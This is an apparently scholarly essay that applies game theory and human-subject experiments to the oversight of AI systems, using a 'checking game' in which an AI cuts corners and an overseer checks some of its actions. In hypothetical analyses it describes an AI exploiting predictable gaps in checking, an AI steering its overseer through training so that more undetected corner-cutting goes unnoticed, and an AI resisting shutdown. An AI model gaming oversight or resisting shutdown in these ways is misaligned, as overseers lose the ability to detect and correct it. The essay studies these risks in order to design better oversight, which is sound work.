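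Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, study typical games instead. They show that when there are many players with few actions each, simple uncoupled rules reach a pure Nash equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one and have no ties. Under one such rule, each player best responds to the last round with some probability and otherwise repeats their previous action. Potential games, by contrast, are extremely rare among these games.

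This result is more encouraging for traffic or markets than for oversight, which usually has few players and many actions. With a fixed number of players, the share of games with the property the result depends on stays below one, however many actions there are. The result also doesn't establish how long convergence takes, and it doesn't cover games without a pure equilibrium, such as the checking game.

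### What no-regret learning guarantees

A weaker requirement is that the learner be no-regret, meaning that its average regret per round, measured as before against the best fixed action, falls to zero whatever the other side does. Multiplicative weights with a suitably shrinking step size meets this requirement.

A player has no regret in the long run if sticking to one action would not have done better on average against the other player's record of actions. When this is true of both players, the frequencies with which each combination of actions occurred form a coarse correlated equilibrium. No-regret learning therefore leads to the set of coarse correlated equilibria almost by definition.

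In the checking game, that set contains only the Nash equilibrium. Let *w* be the share of actions that are cut corners the overseer checks, *x* the share that are compliant and checked, *y* the share that are cut corners and unchecked, and *z* the share that are compliant and unchecked. There are four fixed actions to compare with:

- If the overseer always checked, she would save 4 on each unchecked cut corner and lose 1 on each unchecked compliant action. For this not to pay, 4*y* ≤ *z*.
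- If she never checked, she would save 1 on each checked compliant action and lose 4 on each checked cut corner, so *x* ≤ 4*w*.
- If the AI always cut corners, it would gain 2 on each unchecked compliant action and lose 6 on each checked one, so *z* ≤ 3*x*.
- If it always complied, it would save 6 on each checked cut corner and give up 2 on each unchecked one, so 3*w* ≤ *y*.

Together, these inequalities give *z* ≤ 3*x* ≤ 12*w* ≤ 4*y* ≤ *z*. The chain starts and ends with *z*, so all its terms are equal, and *w* : *x* : *y* : *z* = 1 : 4 : 3 : 12. The shares are 5%, 20%, 15% and 60%, the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

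If neither side has any regret, the long-run rate of undetected corner-cutting must be 15%, even if play cycles or moves in ever longer spells. If we know only that each side's average is right, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%.

The guarantee weakens quickly when some regret remains. If each side still has an average regret of 0.1 per action, which is a tenth of the overseer's equilibrium loss, the same inequalities allow undetected corner-cutting to range from 4% to about 18%.

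Even with no regret, the overseer does much worse than she would by committing to a checking rate just above a quarter. Regret doesn't measure this loss because it is calculated with the AI's past actions held fixed, while commitment helps by changing what the AI does.

In larger games, having no regret no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium. In the ring game, for example, the AI might cut the corner in the inspected part half the time and in the following part the other half, with each part inspected equally often. Each side then earns 1/2 on average. Any fixed action would have earned 1/3, so neither side has any regret, but this isn't the Nash equilibrium, where each earns only 1/3. Some other splits, with the parts still inspected equally often, also give coarse correlated equilibria, and the overseer's detection rate in these can be anything from one third to two thirds.

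The two sides can end up there without communicating, because responding to the same history is enough to correlate their choices. In the checking game, however, the four inequalities form a single closed chain, which rules out such correlation.

Correlated equilibrium is a stricter notion, in which no player can gain by replacing one of her actions with another every time she would play it. In the ring game, it would rule out every split just described except half and half. Hart and Mas-Colell note that, in general, uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria but not Nash equilibria. They suggest, half in jest, a conservation law under which coordination has to appear either in the equilibrium or in the way players learn. All of this concerns averages, and Milionis and colleagues cite work in which the averages behave well while play itself is periodic or even chaotic.

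### Moves that nobody tries

So far, the players have been able to learn what every action would earn, but in games with several steps, they may never reach some parts of the game. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, described where learning can then stop. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best responds to her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Her beliefs about what would follow a move that nobody makes may still be wrong, because no experience contradicts them.

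Suppose an overseer is running an AI system that does poor work. If she leaves it on, she loses 5 per task and the AI gains 2. If she orders a shutdown, the AI can comply or resist. If it complies, she loses 1 and the AI gets 0. If it resists, she loses 10 and the AI loses 6. Complying is better for the AI, so the subgame perfect prediction is that she orders the shutdown and the AI complies. But if she thinks the chance of resistance is more than 4/9, she expects to lose less by leaving the system on, so she never gives the order and never finds out that the AI would have complied.

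This outcome is also a Nash outcome, since it would be stable if the AI really did plan to resist. The same is true in any two-player game where each side has a single belief about the other, because replacing each player's actual plan with the plan the other believes in gives a Nash equilibrium with the same visible play. But the outcome is not subgame perfect, because subgame perfection assumes that the overseer correctly predicts a response she has never seen.

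With three players, the outcome itself can fall outside Nash equilibrium. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game that can be recast as a dispute between two teams, either of which may refer it to an arbiter. The first team gains from a referral if the arbiter would choose one ruling, and the second gains if the arbiter would choose the other. If each team expects the ruling that favours the other, neither refers the dispute, so the arbiter never makes a ruling that could correct their beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, both teams would hold the same, correct belief about the arbiter, and one of them would therefore refer the dispute.

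The conditions under which self-confirming and Nash equilibria coincide are easy to get wrong. The 1993 paper included a theorem that self-confirming equilibria have Nash outcomes if beliefs meet certain consistency conditions. Kamada's *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) disproved it with a counterexample.

Players who know each other's payoffs can correct some false beliefs without testing them. Dekel and colleagues also require that players expect each other to act sensibly in situations that could still arise. An overseer who knew that the AI loses 6 by resisting shutdown would infer that it would comply. This inference is weaker for a trained model than for a person. If shutdown orders never occur in training, training never rewards the model for complying or penalises it for resisting. Its response then depends on how it generalises from other situations, and may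 not be the one with the higher payoff.

The remaining option is to try the move. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about untried moves superstitions, and without enough experimentation players may never escape a bad one. An overseer who put the chance of resistance at one half would expect a single shutdown order to give her a payoff only 0.5 lower than leaving the system on. If the AI complied and would keep complying, her payoff would be 4 higher on every later task.

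## People playing people in inspection and rock-paper-scissors experiments

The learners discussed so far have been formulas, but researchers have also had people play games with mixed equilibria, paying them by results and recording their choices over dozens or hundreds of rounds. The laboratory game closest to oversight is the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to pay for an inspection. As in the checking game, the players' best responses form a cycle, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

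### Raising the penalty in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, turned the inspection game into a game of theft. After earning money in a quiz, half of the 196 participants became potential thieves and half became inspectors for all 30 periods. In each period, the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to find out whether one of the potential thieves had stolen, and earned 10 points for uncovering a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in 15 of the periods and 25 points in the other 15. One experiment started with the low penalty and the other with the high one.

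Inspecting breaks even when half of the potential thieves steal, so the equilibrium theft rate is 50% whatever the penalty. Stealing breaks even at an inspection rate of 5/6 under the low penalty and 1/5 under the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the averages for the 15 periods in each condition.

| | Equilibrium | Low penalty first | High penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
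| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The higher penalty reduced both theft and inspection, whereas the equilibrium predicts a change only in inspection. *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut, 2006), a set of slides on the same experiment, reports average drops of 21 percentage points in theft and 15 in inspection. Inspectors responded to the thieves' penalty, but much less than the equilibrium predicts.

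The difference matters most for thefts that nobody catches. In equilibrium, raising the penalty would increase these from 8% of opportunities to 40%, because inspectors would almost stop inspecting, and that would be a reason not to raise it. In both experiments, they instead fell from about 28% to about 25%, an estimate that uses the midpoints of the observed ranges and treats the two sides' choices as independent.

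The players may just have needed more time. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, compared their behaviour with fictitious play and concluded that people learn only slowly in inspection situations. According to the regression in the 2006 slides, theft rose by about 19 percentage points per 15 periods and inspection by about 10 in the sessions that began with the low penalty, so behaviour had not settled.

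Rauhut and Junker instead favour the explanation that people keep making mistakes. They simulated players who respond to the average behaviour they have met so far. When these players made no mistakes, their average rates matched the equilibrium, but the rates swung widely over time. Adding random noise to their decisions damped the swings and moved the averages away from equilibrium. When noise made up about half of each decision, the simulated rates resembled the human ones under both penalties. The resemblance is suggestive, but they judged it by comparing ranges after the fact and acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

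In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) ran the theft game with 200 people and varied what inspectors stood to gain. In equilibrium, stronger incentives for inspectors reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft fell, but inspections also rose. In both of Rauhut's studies, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the equilibrium predicts, but they also responded to their own, which it does not predict.

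In theory, some penalties do affect how often people break rules. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied an inspection game where the standard analysis predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses for compliance increase them. In a mixed equilibrium, fines and bonuses can have these effects only if they change what an inspection is worth to the inspector. Suppose the overseer in the checking game received 1 for every cut corner she caught. She would then be indifferent between checking and not checking when 6*q* = 1, so the AI would cut corners 17% of the time instead of 20%. If she instead had to pay 1 for every compliant action she checked, checking would be worth less to her, and corner-cutting would rise to 33%. In the experiment, fines did deter violations, but the prediction about bonuses held up less well.

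### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists often model persistent mistakes with quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, given the other player's actual rates. The standard version uses the same logit rule that damped the simple learners' cycle. With a noise level of *μ*, the rates in the checking game satisfy

*q*/(1 − *q*) = e^((2 − 8*p*)/*μ*) and *p*/(1 − *p*) = e^((5*q* − 1)/*μ*).

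The Nash rates don't satisfy these equations, because they make both players indifferent, and an indifferent noisy player picks each action half the time. The AI cuts corners less than half the time only if the overseer checks more than 25% of the time, and she checks less than half the time only if the AI cuts corners less than 20% of the time. Moderate noise therefore raises checking and lowers corner-cutting. Solving the equations for two noise levels, with the original penalty of 6 and the higher one of 18, gives the following rates.

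| Noise level | Penalty | AI cuts corners | Overseer checks | Undetected cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Nash) | 6 | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| None (Nash) | 18 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 18% | 27% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14% | 36% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 5% | 18% | 4% |

At both noise levels, a higher penalty reduces both corner-cutting and checking, as in Rauhut and Junker's experiment. But with a little noise, undetected corner-cutting rises slightly because the drop in checking outweighs the deterrent effect, while with more noise it falls by more than half. An organisation would need to know how noisy its overseers and its AI system are to predict whether a harsher penalty would help.

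Lowering the loss per check also has the effect that Rauhut found in 2015. With a noise level of 0.5 and the original penalty, halving that loss reduces corner-cutting from 14% to 7% and raises checking from 36% to 42%.

### Which equilibrium concept fits best?

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games*, tested quantal response equilibrium and Nash equilibrium against three alternatives on much more data. They used 12 games, half of them constant-sum, with two actions per player and only mixed equilibria. The 108 groups each had four people in one role and four in the other, and played 200 periods with random matching. Slow learning is a less convincing explanation for a bad prediction after 200 periods than after 15.

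Two of the alternatives assume that people rely on small samples. In action-sampling equilibrium, a player best responds to a handful of the other side's actions. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, she tries each of her own actions a few times and picks the one that earned more. In impulse balance equilibrium, a player feels an impulse after each round towards the other action if it would have earned more, with losses counting double. Her behaviour settles, without any optimisation, when the impulses in the two directions balance. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash.

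Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data and found computational errors. In the corrected results, Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and the other four concepts do about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, accepted the corrections but disputed that these four concepts do about equally well. In their tests, both sampling concepts do better than quantal response equilibrium across all games, and no comparison favours quantal response over any of the three alternatives. The two sides also disagree about how much of impulse balance's success comes from counting losses double. FORRT's *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2011 reanalysis as the only reproduction of the study.

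Nobody in this exchange defends Nash equilibrium as the best description of the data, but the models that fit better are harder to use for prediction. Selten and colleagues point out that the noise parameter of quantal response equilibrium varied greatly between the data sets that Brunner and colleagues examined. The best-fitting precision was 0, which means choosing at random, in one case and 3.62 in another. The best sample size for action sampling ranged from 1 to 12. Since these numbers vary so much between simple laboratory games, we can't use a noise level estimated in the laboratory to forecast how an overseer will behave. Impulse balance has no parameter to fit, which is why Selten and colleagues prefer it as a basis for theory.

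### Averages and the order of choices

Economists had already been arguing for two decades about whether people play mixed equilibria in zero-sum games. In these games, equilibrium play is also minimax play, which means each player uses the mixture with the best guaranteed average payoff. In 1987 Barry O'Neill had pairs of students play a card game many times. Each secretly chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player won if both chose the joker, or if they chose different cards and neither was a joker. Otherwise the second player won. In equilibrium, both choose the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of rounds. In the experiment, the joker rates were about 36% and 43%, and the first player won about 41% of rounds.

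James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and rejected minimax. The win rate is a weak test of minimax, since the first player would still win 44% of rounds if both sides picked all four cards equally often. The stronger evidence against minimax was that individual players' choices depended on earlier rounds, whereas a minimax player's choices are independent from round to round. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001) reported results more favourable to minimax in a range of zero-sum games, with some cycling that died out.

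The tendency to avoid repeating oneself, which may look minor in such data, can weaken oversight. Suppose the overseer in the checking game checks 25% of actions overall, the equilibrium rate, but feels that she has done her duty after a check, so she checks the next action only 10% of the time. Otherwise she checks 30% of the time. An AI that can tell whether its last action was checked does best by cutting a corner right after each check and complying the rest of the time. It then cuts corners on 25% of actions and is caught one time in ten, so undetected corner-cutting is 22.5% of actions instead of 15%. The problem would not show up in her long-run checking rate, which is still 25%.

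If a model's context includes whether somebody has just checked its work, and the model scores higher in training when its shortcuts go unnoticed, training would tend to reinforce this pattern. Organisations can prevent this by using a random number generator to choose which actions to review.

### Do people cycle?

When players' choices depend on earlier rounds, the whole group's mix of choices can also cycle. The usual test is rock-paper-scissors, which has a simple mixed equilibrium and an obvious direction for the cycle. If a group plays rock slightly too often, paper does well, and then scissors does.

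In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play 300 rounds in 60 groups of six, with new random pairs each round. A tie paid 1, a loss paid nothing and a win paid between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. The researchers left out one group whose members rarely changed their action. In the remaining groups, players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium of one third each.

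To detect cycles, the researchers plotted how many of the six players chose each action in a round as a point in a triangle, then added up the angles the point moved around the centre. On average, the groups completed one turn every 32 to 56 rounds (0.018 to 0.031 turns per round), depending on the payoff for winning. The rotation was slightly faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first, so it wasn't just a result of players still learning the game. But it was weak, and by the end 11 of the 59 groups had a net rotation in the opposite direction.

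Wang and colleagues explain the cycling with a simple habit. Players who won tended to repeat their action. After a loss, players most often switched to the action that would have beaten their last opponent, when a win paid at least twice as much as a tie. A model using only players' measured responses to wins, losses and ties reproduces the speed of the cycles. It also predicts that each player uses each action a third of the time, so a player's overall frequencies can't distinguish this habit from equilibrium play. A later review, *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), cautions that the model only describes behaviour and that nobody has explained how these habits change with learning.

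The cycles are much clearer when people can react at any moment. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) put people in groups of eight and paid each according to how their choice did against the group's average choice. A coloured map on the screen showed which mixtures of rock, paper and scissors were currently profitable. In some three-minute periods, players could change their mixture continuously, and in others only once every nine seconds. All the games had the same Nash equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. In the stable game, best-responding players should spiral in towards it. In the unstable games, they should end up circling it in a fixed loop, similar to the cycle in Shapley's example but in continuous time.

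Cason and colleagues counted cycles by drawing a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and recording each time the group's average crossed it. Their index is the number of crossings in one direction minus the number in the other, divided by total crossings, so steady rotation gives 1 or −1 and aimless movement gives about 0. The continuous games all produced clear cycles, and reversing the order in which the actions beat each other reversed the rotation.

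Surprisingly, play kept cycling in the stable game, where it should have settled. When players could change strategy instantly, the average period had 24.1 crossings in the expected direction and only 5.8 in the other. The cycles became smaller with experience, but even in later periods play stayed roughly 0.1 from the equilibrium, measured as a distance between mixtures. Cason and colleagues suggest that players adjusted in steps too large for the cycles to die out. Finite steps similarly pushed the simple learners in the checking game outward.

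Average play was much closer to the prediction than play at any given moment. In the stable game with slow continuous adjustment, players averaged 23.6% rock, 26.5% paper and 50.0% scissors. The averages were further off in the unstable games, where paper averaged as much as 34% instead of the predicted 25%. If players respond to the current state of the group, they go around the loop at a steady pace, and their average settles at a point that differs from the Nash equilibrium. That point predicted average play in the unstable games better than the equilibrium did, although players' swings were smaller than the full loop.

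The evidence is less clear on whether people also cycle when everyone moves at once. Cason and colleagues found no significant rotation in the stable game when players changed strategies only every nine seconds, and they cite two earlier experiments that reported no cycles. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) attributes Cason and colleagues' result to two mathematical mistakes in their counting method, and reports significant cycles in all the simultaneous treatments after correcting them. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that people cycle in simultaneous play. Weak cycles are easy to miss in short, noisy records, so an organisation with a few months of audit data probably couldn't rule them out.

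### From students to overseers of AI

The stakes in these experiments were small. At the exchange rate in Rauhut's slides, an inspection cost ten euro cents, and participants earned about 5 euros plus a show-up fee of the same size. Larger stakes might make people more careful. But an overseer of an AI system may also have little personally at stake in a single check. She spends a few minutes of her time, and somebody else often bears the damage from a missed defect.

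Rauhut and Junker's inspectors learned after every period what their potential thief had done, even when they hadn't inspected, whereas an overseer who skips a check usually learns nothing. The laboratory players also had fixed payoffs in points, while an overseer has to guess how much harm a missed defect will do. If people with this much information fail to reach equilibrium in 15 periods, there is little reason to expect an overseer with less information to reach it faster.

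Participants also met a new, randomly chosen opponent each time, which gave them little chance to learn one person's habits. An overseer may work with the same model for months, and a developer may train that model on her past reviews. Predictable patterns in human choices would then be more dangerous than in the laboratory.

The biggest difference is that the opponents in these experiments were human and made mistakes of their own, while a trained model might respond more exactly. Suppose the AI in the checking game makes no mistakes and the overseer has a noise level of 0.5. In the only equilibrium, she checks 25% of the time and the AI cuts corners 9% of the time. If the penalty rises to 18, the AI stops cutting corners altogether, because an overseer who expects to find nothing still checks 12% of the time by mistake, which is enough to deter it. In the earlier calculation with an entropy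 bonus, where only the AI was noisy, it still cut corners 20% of the time, so the deterrence comes from the overseer's surplus checks.

That conclusion depends on what kind of mistakes she makes. Logit noise pulls choices towards 50/50, which is plausible for a student choosing between two buttons. Someone reviewing an AI system's work may instead approve by default and err mostly by not checking. If she also behaves as though a check cost her 2 instead of 1, an AI that makes no mistakes will cut corners 29% of the time under the original penalty, well above the Nash rate of 20%.

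## People playing against a machine that adapts to them

An algorithm that adapts to a person while she adapts to it is more like a trained AI system than another student is. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) ran three experiments with such algorithms at the University of Washington, each with 20 people recruited online. If the title of their paper, *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, is right, people and adaptive machines do reach equilibrium, at least in simple games.

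Each participant moved a cursor left and right across a browser window. The cursor's position was her action, *h*, which ran from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. A bar on the screen showed her current cost, which she had to keep as small as possible. The machine's action, *m*, which she never saw, also affected her cost. Trials lasted 40 seconds in the first experiment and 20 seconds in the other two.

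### The game and its equilibria

The two costs were

human's cost = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

machine's cost = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*.

At a Nash equilibrium, each side minimizes its own cost while treating the other's action as fixed. Setting the derivative of the human's cost with respect to *h* to zero gives *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15, and the same step for the machine gives *m* = *h*. Both conditions hold only at *h* = *m* = −0.2, where the human's cost is 0.144.

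A human who leads does better. She knows the machine will match her action, so she can replace *m* with *h* before minimizing her cost. The cost becomes 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2, where it equals 0.08. This is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. She gains because she wants the machine's action to be high, and the machine raises its action when she raises hers.

The table gives these two outcomes and the targets of the later experiments.

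| Outcome | Human's action | Machine's action | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Play settles much more easily in this game than in the checking game. Each player's cost curve has a single lowest point, so neither player needs to mix actions. The curvature also damps movement, so if both players followed the gradients of their own costs in small steps, play would settle at the Nash point whatever their relative speeds. In the checking game, each player's expected payoff is linear in her own rate, so nothing damps the cycle.

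### The machine's speed

In the first experiment, the machine followed the gradient of its cost function, moving a fixed fraction of the way towards the person's current position at every update. The researchers used seven fractions, from 0 to 1, and each person played each of them twice in random order. With 60 updates a second, the machine took about four seconds to close half the gap at a fraction of 0.003, and about a tenth of a second at 0.1. The program swapped left and right at random between trials so that people couldn't memorize the best position.

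People's median actions moved from the Nash point (−0.2) with the slowest-adapting machine to the Stackelberg point (0.2) with the fastest. Statistical tests could not distinguish their actions from the predicted point in either case.

Speed would not have had this effect on gradient learners. When the two simple learners in the checking game adapted at different speeds, the shape of their cycle changed but its centre did not. Speed mattered here because people seem to have judged a move by what then happened to the bar, which included the machine's reaction. Suppose a person judges each small move after a share *s* of that reaction has arrived. Play then settles at

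*h* = (11*s* − 5)/(25 + 5*s*).

This is −0.2 if she sees none of the reaction, about 0.02 if she sees half of it and 0.2 if she sees all of it. Play can therefore end up between the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria or at either one, depending on the machine's speed relative to the person's patience. Chasnov and colleagues used a similar simulated person, who tries a small change, waits for some machine updates and then takes a step.

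Chasnov's (2024) thesis, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, treats the fast end as a case of timescale separation, where one party has settled before the other moves. By the same logic, a patient overseer would do better in the checking game. Suppose play is at the Nash equilibrium and she raises her checking rate from 25% to 26%. If she judges the change before the AI reacts, it seems to make no difference, because at equilibrium she is indifferent between checking and not checking. If she waits until the AI has fully adjusted, she finds that it has stopped cutting corners and her loss has fallen from 1 to 0.26 per action.

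### What the person can see

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the speed experiment in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, with groups of 30 people, five adaptation rates and 25-second trials. In the main version, each side controlled two numbers instead of one. The human's two numbers were both −0.25 at the Nash equilibrium and both 0.25 at the Stackelberg equilibrium.

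One group of participants saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Their median actions were near the Nash point when the machine adapted at a rate of 0.001, near zero at 0.01, and near the Stackelberg point at 0.1. The result at 0.01 is what one would expect if people judged their moves after the machine had partly reacted.

Another group saw a grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show what their cost would be at each nearby position if the machine's action stayed the same. These people's actions shifted towards the Nash point. Their cost also no longer fell steadily as the machine got faster, and rose at the middle rate. The dots were accurate but encouraged short-sighted moves, because the lightest ones marked the best response to the machine's current action, and the machine moved once the person did. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the dots when they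 found it hard to anticipate the machine.

An overseer's dashboard could mislead her in the same way. If she checks 26% of actions and the AI complies as a result, her checks will find no violations and will all look wasted. Never checking would have saved her 0.26 per action, but only if the AI had kept complying without the checks.

The evidence for an effect of the display is weaker than that for an effect of speed. Isa and colleagues report medians without significance tests. The program also recorded 60 samples a second with the circle but only 24 with the dots. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published procedure indicates, it was two and a half times slower in the dots group at the same nominal rate. A slower machine would move play towards Nash even if the display had no effect.

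### A machine that estimates how people respond

In the second of Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, the machine responded to the person's position *h* with *m* = *Lh*, where the slope *L* determined how strongly it reacted. *L* started at 1, so the machine initially matched her position.

The machine then measured how she reacted to it by playing one trial with the rule and another with a small constant added to its action. It estimated the slope of her response by dividing the change in her median action by the change in its own. Economists call such a belief about the other side's reactions a conjecture. The machine chose the *L* that would be best if the conjecture were correct, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

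In theory, a person who minimizes her cost when *L* = 1 has a response slope of −0.2, so she moves 0.2 to the left for every 1 the machine moves to the right. The machine's best slope is then about 1.17. Her response slope changes when the machine adopts this new slope, so the machine has to estimate hers again. Each round roughly halves the remaining distance to a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally given a conjecture about how the other responds, and both conjectures are correct. At this equilibrium, the machine's slope is about 1.35 and the human's is about −0.54.

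Chasnov and colleagues found a significant shift towards this equilibrium in the response slopes but not in the actions. The final slopes were statistically indistinguishable from the predicted ones, but the final actions differed significantly from both the Stackelberg point (0.2) and the predicted equilibrium (0.276). The published test statistics imply that people's final actions averaged about 0.25, two thirds of the way from the Stackelberg point to the predicted equilibrium.

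Better knowledge of the human made the machine worse off. In theory, the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043 while the human's falls from 0.080 to 0.060, and the observed costs moved in the same directions. The machine kept choosing the best reply to the human's last response without accounting for how she would respond differently to a new rule. A model may therefore gain nothing from predicting its overseer accurately.

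### A machine that steers people

The algorithm in the third experiment was simpler and much more effective. The machine played one trial with the rule *m* = *Lh* and another with a slightly different *L*, compared its costs in the two trials, and adjusted *L* in the direction that lowered them. It needed no model of the person. This algorithm is a form of policy gradient, a family of methods that developers also use to train AI models on scores.

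Substituting *m* = *Lh* into the human's cost makes the term proportional to *h* equal to (2/15 − 22*L*/75)*h*. When *L* = 1, the coefficient is negative, so she can lower her cost by moving right. When *L* = 5/11, it is zero, and her cost is lowest at *h* = 0. The machine's action is then also 0, which is its own optimum. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, because the leader commits to a response rule instead of an action. The human is still playing optimally, since 0 is her best position against that rule.

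Over ten rounds, people's actions moved most of the way from the Stackelberg point to the machine's optimum. The test statistics imply that their final average action was about 0.04. The machine's slope was still significantly above 5/11, but its costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible.

That last comparison may not hold. Chasnov and colleagues describe tests on 20 data points, but the effect sizes and P values for this experiment are consistent with about ten. With 20, the same test statistic would have put the difference between people's final actions and the machine's optimum at about the threshold for significance. But the movement away from the Stackelberg point is too large to be in doubt.

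People's actions could also have ended up near 0 because 0 was the middle of the window, so the researchers repeated the experiment with nine different optima for the machine, some of them off-centre. People's actions again moved to the machine's optimum. The same happened when the machine started with a slope of 0, and when the human's cost function had a different mathematical form.

At the machine's optimum, the human's loss is 0.096, which is 20% more than when she leads but a third less than at the Nash equilibrium. Comparing her results with the Nash prediction would therefore not reveal that the machine had steered her.

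The checking game allows something similar. Suppose the AI's training is slow and the overseer adjusts quickly to the AI's rate of corner-cutting. As long as that rate is below 20%, her best response is never to check, so training that compares the AI's average payoffs at different rates would push corner-cutting up to just under 20%. The AI would then gain almost 0.4 per action, compared with nothing at the Nash equilibrium, and undetected corner-cutting would rise from 15% to almost 20%. The overseer's average loss would still be about 1, so she would have no sign that anything had changed.

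Chasnov's thesis warns that highly capable AI systems may find ways to influence people without their noticing. The experiment suggests that this doesn't take much capability, because the machine adjusted one number, using only its own costs from pairs of 20-second trials.

### How much mutual learning took place?

Only one side was learning for most of the time, although the word "converges" in the title suggests that two learners settled down together. At the slowest rate in the speed experiment, the machine did not adapt. It stayed fixed at −0.2, its Nash equilibrium action, and a person's best response to −0.2 is also −0.2. At the fastest rate, it copied the person's position at every update, so the person's cost depended only on their own action. In both conditions, the person only had to find the lowest point of a fixed cost curve. The detailed test results cover only these two rates.

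In the other two experiments, the machine changed its rule only between trials, so the person again faced a fixed curve within each trial. Both sides adapted at the same time only at the middle rates of the speed experiment.

With the slowest moving machine, Isa and colleagues' experiment also mainly tested whether people could respond well to a nearly fixed opponent, so it does little to fill this gap. They started the machine at 0.1 in each direction, which they describe as away from both equilibria. But its Nash action was 0.13, and a person's best response to 0.1 was about −0.24, almost the same as her Nash action of −0.25.

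The experiments are good evidence that people can minimize a cost they can see, whatever rule the machine uses. Chasnov and colleagues draw the same conclusion and add that the machine can select among equilibria by changing how it learns. Whoever designs the training can therefore choose among those equilibria. The experiments don't establish that two independent learners would find the same equilibrium.

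Other experiments come closer to mutual learning. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play continuous movement games, including a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting. The pairs mostly reached Nash outcomes, but people who played both sides, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions.

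In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people did a tracking task with a controller that estimated their goals as they moved. When participants were active, the estimates levelled off within about 15 seconds. The researchers call this behaviour an "apparent Nash equilibrium" because it is an equilibrium under their fitted model of the human's costs. This is weaker evidence of equilibrium than a match with costs set in advance, because a model fitted to steady behaviour tends to make that behaviour look optimal.

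Burden has since worked with Amy Orsborn on interfaces that learn while their users learn. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes participants who move a cursor by contracting their forearm muscles. The interface is meant to help the user, so they have less reason to work against each other than an overseer and an AI that gains from shortcuts do.

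Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) published their study in *Scientific Reports* under the same title. No one seems to have independently replicated it yet. Isa and colleagues' study comes closest, but all three of the original researchers took part in it.

Conditions in these experiments were also unusually good for learning. The bar responded immediately to every movement, and overseers rarely get such feedback. Participants found the best position even though they were paid a fixed $2 however well they did, which suggests that the task was easy, and they rated it as undemanding.

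The checking game would be much harder even with instant feedback. If the researchers fixed the AI at its Nash rate of 20%, the overseer would have no reason to prefer one checking rate over another, so this condition would no longer produce the Nash equilibrium.

The overseer could learn from an AI that responded at once to her checking rate, but a small mistake could greatly increase her loss. If she checks slightly more than 25% of the time, the AI complies and her loss is about 0.25, but if she checks slightly less, it always cuts corners and her loss is about 4. In the Washington game, a person who missed her best position by 0.1 increased her loss only from 0.080 to 0.084. An average that is statistically indistinguishable from the prediction is good enough in that game, but an overseer whose checking rate was right only on average would fall below 25% about half the time.

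## People against algorithms in matrix games and markets

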